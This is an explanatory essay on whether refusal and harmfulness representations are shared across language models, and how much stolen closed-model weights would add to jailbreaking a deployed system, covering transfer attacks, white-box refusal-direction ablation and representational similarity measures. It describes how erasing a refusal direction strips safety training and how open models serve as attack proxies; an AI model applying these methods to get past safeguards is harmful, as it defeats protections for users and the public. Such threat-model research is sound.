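# Similarity of safety representations across AI models and what it means for the theft of model weights

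## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers publish open models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, as files that anyone can download and run. Others keep their strongest models closed, storing them on their own servers and selling access over the internet. In both cases the model file consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that define the model, and a thief would want the weights of a closed model.

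Researchers have found signs that models from different developers encode similar things in similar ways, perhaps including the signal that marks a request as one to refuse. If so, an attacker might be able to learn much of what a stolen model would reveal by studying a freely available one. The practical question is what a thief could learn from a closed model's weights about attacking the deployed model that they couldn't learn from an open model. The deployed model is the copy the developer runs for its customers, often with tools and private data attached that a thief's own copy would lack. The more a thief could learn only from the closed model's weights, the more keeping them secret protects the deployed model from attack, though secrecy may also protect other things.

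### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve these predictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns this way, and says the largest models need terabytes of storage. Open models are often smaller. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied open models ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

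When someone sends the model a prompt, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{what layer } l \text{ adds}$$

Each layer has a part called attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and the running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream.

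Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations change with every input. Anyone who holds the weights can compute every activation for any text and alter them partway through the computation to see the effect, whereas a customer using a chat window sees only the text that comes out.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Many researchers think that a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, in roughly the way that "north" is a direction on a map: moving a point along it changes how much of the concept is present and leaves other things mostly alone. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which names harmfulness among its examples, gives the usual formal version. An activation $h$ is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular unit directions,

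$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

and the projection of $h$ onto a direction $v$, the sum of the products of their matching entries, approximates how strongly that concept is present.

The idea goes back to word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction represents gender. Researchers later found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that when the researchers forced the activation along this direction to ten times its normal maximum, the model described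 itself as the bridge. This intervention matters more than the correlation with text and pictures because it shows that the direction helps produce the model's output. Broader traits can behave the same way. For example, Anthropic has linked the helpful-assistant manner of several open models to a single direction.

Some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues also point out that evidence of a linear representation in one model does not guarantee that a model with different training data or a different architecture has one too.

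### Refusal and jailbreaks

After its first round of training on internet text, a model will continue almost any passage, harmful or not. Developers then train it further, often in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers, written or chosen by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. Developers also use these stages to teach the model to politely refuse some requests, such as those for help with a serious crime.

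This later training curbs harmful output but does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, notes that attackers can target the fine-tuning to recover the underlying abilities. A jailbreak does this through the prompt alone, by getting the model to give help it was trained to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance with role-play, and find others by automated search. The most direct kind of search uses the weights to calculate which changes to the text would bring the model closer to complying, so an outsider cannot run it on a closed model.

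### Three levels of access

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, as a developer's staff do when they test a model they trained. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the replies, as any chatbot subscriber can. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, like an outsider who has read a published description of a model's architecture but has no copy of the weights.

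Taken literally, NIST's general definition would class a thief who copied only the weights as a grey-box attacker, because the thief would know the parameters but not the training data. NIST's chapter on generative AI uses a looser definition, in which white-box attackers have full knowledge of the system "including model weights". MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, requires the architecture, the parameters and the set of categories the model works with, but does not mention training data. Jailbreak research mostly follows the looser usage, in which white-box access means access to weights and activations. For example, Arditi and colleagues call their method white-box, and they developed it on openly released models.

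The stricter definition is still useful because a deployed system includes more than its main model. Vassilev and colleagues list separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers, logs that let staff spot misuse, and bans for offending accounts. A thief could have a perfect copy of the main model and know nothing about these safeguards.

An attacker can also have different access to different models. Someone with an open model on their own computer has white-box access to it, but black-box access to a closed model through its public interface. MITRE notes that a stolen copy lets attackers test offline, where defenders can hardly see them. A downloaded open model gives the same privacy until the attacker tries the attack on the real target. In a transfer attack, the attacker follows these steps, building the attack on a source model and then sending it to the target. Vassilev and colleagues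 therefore treat open models as a feasible way to attack closed systems.

### The argument in five premises

The case that stolen weights would add little to such an attack has five premises:

1. Separately trained models represent inputs in similar ways. Researchers call this universality.
2. The likeness extends to safety concepts in particular, such as harmfulness and refusal.
3. Because of this likeness, an attack found on one model tends to work on another.
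4. An attacker can obtain a good enough proxy, meaning a model to inspect in place of the target, without stealing anything.
5. Once the attacker has such a proxy, the target's exact weights add little.

The conclusion is that theft has low marginal attack value. That value is a difference between two success rates against the deployed system:

$$\text{marginal attack value} = S_{\text{stolen weights}} - S_{\text{best alternative}}$$

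Suppose an attacker with the stolen weights succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts. Theft raises the success rate by 5 percentage points if the best alternative succeeds in 85 per cent of attempts, and by 70 points if it succeeds in 20 per cent. The measure leaves out other reasons for stealing a model, such as running it without any restrictions, so a value of zero would not mean that theft is harmless.

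Each premise can fail by itself. Models might represent animals and grammar similarly but differ on refusal, which each developer trains with its own data and policy. Premise 2 would then be false, but premise 1 could still be true. Premise 3 is a claim about causes, so a high transfer rate does not settle it. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that different models learn intersecting decision boundaries, which fits the premise. They also cite a study that traced transfer to two other factors, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the model used to build the attack. Attacks built on almost any model will work against a badly defended target, whether or not the two models have similar activations.

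For premise 4, the attacker can download an open model, or go further and train an imitation on the target's own answers, which is called distillation. Distillation already happens on a large scale, according to a warning from US agencies about six China-based firms (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Those campaigns targeted capabilities, though, and an imitation that matches the target's coding skill may not share its weak points.

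The conclusion depends most on premise 5, which the other premises support least. Even if proxies were easy to find and attacks transferred fairly often, having the exact weights might still raise an attacker's success from occasional to reliable. The conclusion could also be true even if premises 1 to 4 were all false. Some automated jailbreak methods need only query access to the target, with a second model proposing attacks and a third judging the replies. If those methods nearly always succeeded, having the weights would help an attacker little, however different the models were internally.

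### Three claims that sound alike

People discussing shared safety representations tend to conflate three claims: that every model has a refusal direction, that the refusal directions of different models correspond, and that the same text jailbreaks different models. These claims require different evidence and matter to different attackers.

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. Erasing it from the activations stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) describes research that separates a model's representation of harmfulness from its tendency to refuse. Even if every model had a single, clear refusal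 direction, that would not show that the directions were similar across models, or that knowing one would help anyone find another.

Two models' refusal directions correspond if some map between the models' activation spaces carries one direction onto the other. A map is necessary because activations from different models can't be compared entry by entry. The 17th entry of an activation in one model is unrelated to the 17th entry in another, and the two vectors may have different numbers of entries.

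*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple case to show how far this is from the claim about text. One network turns an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ with $H$ entries and computes its output by projecting the activation onto a direction $w$, so that $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network is the same except that every activation is rotated, $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and the direction is rotated to match, $\tilde w = Q^{T} w$. The two directions therefore correspond perfectly under a known map. The rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack that changes the input does the same harm to both.

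An attacker who changes the first network's activations has the most effect by pushing them along $w$. If the attacker adds the same numbers to the second network's activations without rotating them, the effect is multiplied by $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation, this factor averages zero and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 entries, that is a little over 1 per cent of the original effect, and the push is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way.

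Real models behave much like this. Gupta and colleagues optimised attacks made of vectors, which they fed directly into a language model in place of words, and tried them on other models with activations of the same length. The attacks worked on the models they were built for but almost never on the others, except where the two models' representations were already closely aligned. Attacks made of ordinary text did transfer between models that handle both images and text, but a single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the models it had not been built on. Real models, unlike the two networks in the simple case, do not compute the same function, and a map that fits well on everyday text may fit badly on the strange inputs that make up many jailbreaks. A text that works on one model may therefore fail on another even when their directions correspond.

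Only the claim about text directly helps an attacker without the weights, because such an attacker can send the target only text. Adding or erasing a direction requires control of the target's activations, and hence its weights. A thief who had the weights could find the target's own refusal direction and would not need one from another model. Corresponding directions help an attacker without the weights only indirectly, as a hint about which open models are worth practising on.

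## How similarity between two models is measured and how much there is

Premise 1 is that separately trained models represent inputs in similar ways. Published similarity scores range from almost 0 to almost 1, because they depend heavily on the measure and the inputs researchers choose. A claim that two models are "90 per cent similar" means little without knowing which measure and inputs were used.

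### Why comparing activations entry by entry fails

Two models' activations can differ in width, as they do between Google's Gemma-2-2B (2,304 entries) and the larger Gemma-2-9B (3,584). Even at equal width, their axes are largely arbitrary, because training starts from random weights and little in it ties a concept to a particular entry. The axes of real models are somewhat less arbitrary than those of the two rotated networks in Gupta and colleagues' simple case. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compared 12 language models from six families on 627 sentences, and rotated one model's coordinates to test whether the match depended on the original axes. It found that the axes are partly canonical, meaning that separately trained models share them to some extent. This overlap is not enough to read one model's activations in another's coordinates.

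Researchers usually give both models the same prompts and compare how the representations of those prompts relate to each other within each model. For example, if a question about bread is close to a question about cakes and far from a question about tax in one model, they check whether the same is true in the other. Rotation doesn't change distances or angles, so it doesn't matter which axes each model uses.

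### Neighbours, overall layout and fitted maps

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the easiest measure to calculate by hand. For each prompt, researchers list the prompts whose activations are closest to it in each model, calculate how much the two lists overlap, and average the results over all prompts. Suppose a prompt's two nearest neighbours are B and C in one model, and B and D in the other. The lists share one prompt, B, and contain three different prompts in total, so the overlap is 1/3. Some researchers divide by the length of one list instead, which gives 1/2.

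Two unrelated models would share some neighbours by chance. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours each, any given prompt has about a 1 per cent chance of being on a list, so two random lists share one prompt on average. The two lists then contain 199 different prompts, which makes the chance overlap 1/199, or about 0.005. Dividing by the length of one list instead gives 0.01. An overlap of 0.2 would be 40 times the chance level, but about two thirds of each prompt's neighbours would still differ between the two models.

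Global measures use every pair of prompts, including those far apart. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, the researcher fills a table with the dot product of every pair of activations, after subtracting the average activation. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

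This equals 1 when the tables are proportional, such as when one model is a rotated copy of the other. A similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distances between all pairs of prompts in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

The remaining approach is to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's and see how well it predicts them. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, describe two versions. In both, the researcher looks for the matrix $M$ that minimises

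$$\lVert X - YM \rVert^2$$

where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations for the same prompts. A Procrustes fit allows only rotations and reflections, while an unrestricted linear fit can also stretch and shear the space. The extra freedom has a cost: with fewer prompts than entries, an unrestricted map can usually match the training prompts perfectly even if the models have nothing in common. A fair test needs prompts that played no part in the fitting.

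Finding where a direction in one model would lie in another requires fitting a map between them. Every prompt can have the same neighbours in both models even if no linear map between them fits well, for instance when one model's space is a bent version of the other's.

Rotation alone can align different models' activations under some conditions. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) used only rotations to map five language models from four organisations into one space. At the final layer, an input's activation in one model could be used to identify the same input in another 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The result held for ordinary English with unfamiliar grammar, but not for mathematical and logical notation, and not in the middle layers. The failure in the middle layers matters here because other researchers have found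 that those layers give better directions for removing refusal, as Lan and colleagues note in work described below. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also reports approximate agreement after a rotation, including between language models from different families.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the boldest version of premise 1. It proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from pictures rather than text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall and the world outside as what casts them.

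The researchers compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. They also compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the captions to a language model and the pictures to a vision model, then checked whether a caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's representations matched its picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model's. Better language models matched vision models more closely.

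Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of this similarity. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so general-purpose training narrows the options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes unusual ones less likely.

They also worked out an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. Suppose a model learns to tell which observations occur close together in time. Under some conditions, the dot product of its representations of observations $a$ and $b$ ends up as

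$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so a model of either kind learns the same layout. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains real models. Different training sets may have different co-occurrence statistics, activations may have too few dimensions to hold all of them, and it is less clear how the formula applies to large language models, since the derivation covers a different kind of training.

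The measured agreement was also modest. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

### How model size inflates the scores

Higher similarity scores among larger models are weak evidence that those models are more alike if the measure itself rises with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that many similarity measures do rise with size.

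One is width. When activations have many entries and the test has few prompts, unrelated activations line up by accident. If two models' activations were pure random noise with $d$ entries, CKA over $n$ prompts would come to roughly

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 entries and 1,024 prompts, two models with nothing in common would score 0.8. With 100,000 prompts, the score falls to about 0.04. Real activations are far from pure noise, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level doesn't depend on the model's width. If the researcher divides the number of shared neighbours by the length of a list, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ prompts.

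Deeper models can also score as more similar just because they have more layers. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the best score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, while two with 4 layers each have 16. Even if no layers are related, the best of 1,024 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 16.

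Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by measuring what chance would produce in each comparison. They kept one model's activations in order and shuffled the other's, so that the activation for a caption about a castle might line up with the activation for a picture of a frog. This destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width, the depth and the number of inputs unchanged. They shuffled many times, recomputed the score each time, and set a threshold $\tau$ near the top of the chance scores, typically at the 95th percentile. The corrected score is

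$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.40, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17 and a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0. Each chance score came from applying one shuffle to all layers at once and again taking the best pair of layers, so the chance scores had the same advantage as the real score.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of captions and pictures with 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before the correction, CKA rose steeply with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which inputs they place near each other, and found little evidence that models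 converge on the overall layout. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Bangachev and colleagues dispute this account of width, arguing that real activations have too much structure for random numbers to be a reliable guide to how they behave. On their view, a wider model has more room to keep its concept directions nearly perpendicular, so concepts interfere less and its representations become more like those of other models. If they are right, the correction might remove some real similarity as well as the spurious similarity. They found that the directions they extracted are closer to perpendicular in wider models, but they did not show that this accounts for the whole trend.

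A corrected score above zero shows only that two models have something in common, which most people would already expect of models that can recognize the same objects. It doesn't show whether the models are similar enough for anything found in one to be useful in the other.

### Which kinds of agreement survive

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that Gröger and colleagues had not separated these two differences, and that whether a measure uses exact distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

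To separate them, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they treated the inputs as points and linked them all into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length of links. They then counted the links that each pair of trees had in common. After the same shuffling correction, all 204 pairs of language and vision models shared more links than chance would explain, and the agreement generally rose with ability. Pairs that scored high on neighbours also tended to score high on links, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

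You and colleagues then gave less credit to a shared neighbour or link when the two models disagreed about its length. On their most lenient setting, a 10 per cent disagreement reduced the credit by about 9 per cent, and the scores kept 83 to 86 per cent of their original value. On a setting ten times stricter, the same disagreement reduced the credit by about 60 per cent, and the scores kept 35 to 39 per cent. When the setting was ten times stricter again, they kept less than 6 per cent. The upward trend with ability also flattened at both scales, which is more telling than the lower scores because a stricter test always lowers them. Models thus appear to converge on which inputs belong together, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

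Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute that the surviving agreement is even local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1 per cent, and in a collection that small, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a language model's neighbours and a vision model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models found better neighbours in the larger collection, but they found different ones. For example, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model might find captions about the same make.

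These disputes all concern comparisons between language models and vision models. An attacker would compare two language models, and such pairs agree much more. In the same enlarged collections, overlap between models of the same kind, such as two sizes of the OpenLlama language model, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models detailed captions of pictures from a single category. The models ordered the captions by similarity almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families.

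Wu and Khosla found much less similarity among 16 language models, ranging from GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. On web text, the rank correlation between two models' sentence distances averaged about 0.53. It dropped to about 0.10 when they counted only the pairs of sentences that at least one model placed among the closest 0.5 per cent, and was still only 0.31 at the closest 20 per cent. Their models were more varied than Koepke and colleagues', and short web sentences contain less information than long captions. Some of the drop may also be statistical, because distances among near neighbours cover a narrow range, so small disagreements change their order more easily. Even so, these results make it risky to assume that two language models draw fine distinctions in the same way.

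Similarity also depends on the kind of text. Wu and Khosla found that agreement weakened when they replaced normal sentences with lists of words, or with grammatical sentences made of invented words. Bangachev and colleagues used single words to compare language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search. The two kinds of model agreed more closely on common words than on rare ones. The agreement fell roughly in line with $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency, as it would if models had too few examples of rare words to place them precisely. Both findings suggest that similarity scores from everyday prose overstate the agreement on unusual inputs, including the garbled strings that some automated jailbreak searches produce.

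### Whether models share individual features

Two models could represent the same prompts as similar for different reasons, so some researchers look for matching features inside the models. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as numbers or nationalities.

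Bangachev and colleagues think such features are what models share. Starting from the linear representation hypothesis, they propose that every model represents an input with the same short list of attributes but gives those attributes different directions and emphasis. Inputs that share many attributes would then be neighbours in any good model, although their exact distances may differ, which would explain the pattern Gröger and colleagues found. Bangachev and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders on language, text-embedding, image and mixed models of up to 4 billion parameters. The lists of active features usually gave higher neighbour overlap than the raw activations did. Most exceptions were pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, so the result is weaker evidence about two language models than about a language model and a vision model.

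Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the same text through two models, paired each feature with the one in the other model that was active on the same tokens, and tested whether the paired features had a similar arrangement in space. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the paired features scored 0.70 on a measure of matching directions, against 0.009 for random pairs. They scored only 0.195 on RSA, which compares distances. These scores cover only the features that do correspond, because the researchers discarded pairs that looked like poor matches, typically keeping about 20 per cent. The models also split text into tokens in the same way and mostly came from the same family.

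Some of the mismatch comes from the sparse autoencoders used to find the features. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points often produce different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear on every run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface details of the text and matter little individually. They also fall within the same regions of the space on each run, as if each autoencoder divided the same region differently. Two models might therefore share more than one-to-one feature matching shows.

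Newer work avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four small models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared dictionary accounted for 80.3 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries. Its features also rose and fell together across models far more than features matched after separate training did. But the training rewarded features that could rebuild the other models' activations, so some of this agreement comes from the training itself. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

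A better test is to include a model that wasn't used to build the dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translated four models' activations into a common space, then trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on them, with 32 active at a time. On matching inputs, the overlap between two models' active features was between 0.59 and 0.61, calculated the same way as the 1/3 in the example of B, C and D, so they shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included an OLMo model, which was added only after the dictionary was complete. This is probably the best evidence so far that features carry over to a new model, although a translation must first be fitted for that model, which requires access to its activations.

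### From ordinary text to safety concepts

In Premise 1, we can claim that, on ordinary text, language models from different developers overlap far more than chance would predict in which inputs they represent as similar, and that many of their features have counterparts in other models. The evidence doesn't support calling the models interchangeable, because they overlap less on fine distinctions and unusual inputs.

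These scores don't show that the models represent safety concepts similarly. A global score averages over everything that varies in the test text, so two models' refusal directions could be completely different without changing it noticeably. If one model's activations vary in 100 equally strong and unrelated ways, one of which is refusal, and another model's vary only in the other 99, their CKA is $\sqrt{0.99}$, or about 0.995. The effect would be even smaller in practice, because Wikipedia captions and web pages contain few requests that a model would refuse.

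The causes of convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed apply more to harmfulness than to refusal. People write about violence, fraud and poison all over the internet, and any model that predicts text well has to keep track of them, so separately trained models may well represent harmfulness in similar ways. What a model refuses, however, depends on its developer's policy and a much smaller set of training examples.

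*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) provides direct evidence of such differences. It trained a joint dictionary for a Qwen model and a Llama model, with a section reserved for features that only one of them has. A feature found only in Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one found only in Llama controlled claims of American exceptionalism. The method would have put some features in the reserved section regardless, so these examples can't show how common exclusive features are. But censorship is close to refusal, and the Qwen feature that controlled it had no counterpart in Llama.

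By contrast, *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arrangement of 1,036 concepts related to safety and alignment, such as honesty as opposed to deception, is shared across six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of stories, one showing the concept and one its opposite. The concept's direction in each model was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story. Adding a direction to a model's activations also changed its answers in the expected way.

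This is much closer to what premise 2 needs than any score on web text. But a direction derived from stories about deception mainly captures how a model represents deception in what it reads, whereas refusal is something a model does. A refusal direction could respond to the harm in a request, to alarming words, or to the style of the prompts in a developer's training set. Similar layouts can't show which of these it responds to, because similarity of structure does not determine what an internal state represents, as Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Finding out takes experiments on requests that the models actually refuse.

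## What a refusal direction is and whether models share one

Premise 2 is that the similarity between models extends to safety concepts such as harmfulness and refusal. Researchers have studied refusal most closely, partly because refusals are easy to recognize. Most of that work builds on Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

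Researchers run two sets of requests through a model, one harmful and one harmless, and record the activations at the same layer and the same place in the prompt. The refusal direction is the average activation for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\text{harmful}_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(\text{harmless}_j)$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and the refusal direction is their difference, (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). The projections onto this direction are 8.0 and 7.6 for the harmful requests and 3.0 and 2.6 for the harmless ones, so the projection separates the two groups.

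Cosine similarity shows whether two directions in the same model agree:

$$\cos(r, s) = \frac{r \cdot s}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert s \rVert}$$

If a different set of harmful requests gave the direction (4, 3), the cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96, and the two directions would be almost the same. A direction of (4, −3) would give a cosine of 0, so the two would be perpendicular. Two random directions with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 indicates a strong relationship even though the directions are 60 degrees apart. Directions from different models can't be compared this way, because the models' activations use different coordinates.

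The subtraction always gives some direction, even for a model that never refuses anything. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, so the direction might only reflect alarming words. To show that it affects refusal, researchers need a causal test, in which they erase or add the direction and see whether refusals change. In the example, erasing the direction moves the harmful request at (4, 7) and the harmless one at (1, 3) to the same point, (−0.8, 0.6), so later layers could no longer distinguish them.

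### The original finding

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed many candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set. They tested that direction on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used another model to judge whether answers to the harmful instructions were unsafe.

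Erasing the direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made Gemma 7B refuse to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics, so the drop in refusals was not just a result of damage to the models. Scores did fall on TruthfulQA, whose questions cover subjects close to what models are trained to refuse, such as misinformation and stereotypes.

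The direction controlled refusal better in some model families than in others. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, removing it led Qwen 7B to give harmful answers 79 per cent of the time. Llama-2 7B did so only 23 per cent of the time with its default system prompt, but 80 per cent of the time without it. The prompt evidently kept Llama refusing through some mechanism that removing the direction didn't block, while it made little difference to Qwen.

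Arditi and colleagues presented their work as proof that refusal directions exist, but warned that the finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also left open what the directions represent. A refusal direction is named for its effect on the model when researchers change it, but it might represent something like harm or danger.

### Harm, danger and the decision to refuse

Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose experiments *Minionese* summarises, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction was in the activations at the request, and the refusal direction was in those just after it, where the model is about to reply. Changing one direction had different effects from changing the other. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may mix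 the two directions, since the requests differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them.

A refusal direction computed from one kind of request can also affect how a model responds to a very different kind of message. Some models refuse to engage with messages from people with suicidal thoughts, even though these messages disclose distress and don't ask for help with anything harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. They erased these directions in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that most often refused the messages disclosing suicidal thoughts. In samples chosen to contain many refusals, outright refusals of those messages fell from between 19 and 31 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

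The direction therefore responds to more than harmful requests. Erasing it also made both models less likely to name the risk of suicide in their replies, and in most comparisons the replies scored worse on a rubric for unsafe or unhelpful responses. The direction seems to carry some information about danger as well as affecting whether the models refuse.

### The same direction in different languages

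A refusal direction computed from English requests also affects refusal in other languages, which suggests that it reflects more than particular English words. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by translating harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Thai. Erasing the English direction made models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answer many more harmful requests in every language tested.

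They then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests in three models, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Erasing any of these directions made the models comply with roughly 90 per cent or more of harmful requests in nearly all the languages. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel. So within each model, refusal depends on something more abstract than the wording of the request.

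Yoruba was the exception. The three models complied with 57 to 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, and adding a refusal direction reduced compliance less than it did in other languages.

Parallel refusal directions also didn't make refusal equally reliable across languages. Wang and colleagues measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separated in each language, on a scale where 1 means completely separate and 0 means overlapping. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German. Requests that got past the model's refusals lay between the two groups. Two languages can share a refusal direction while one is much easier to exploit, and the same could be true of two models.

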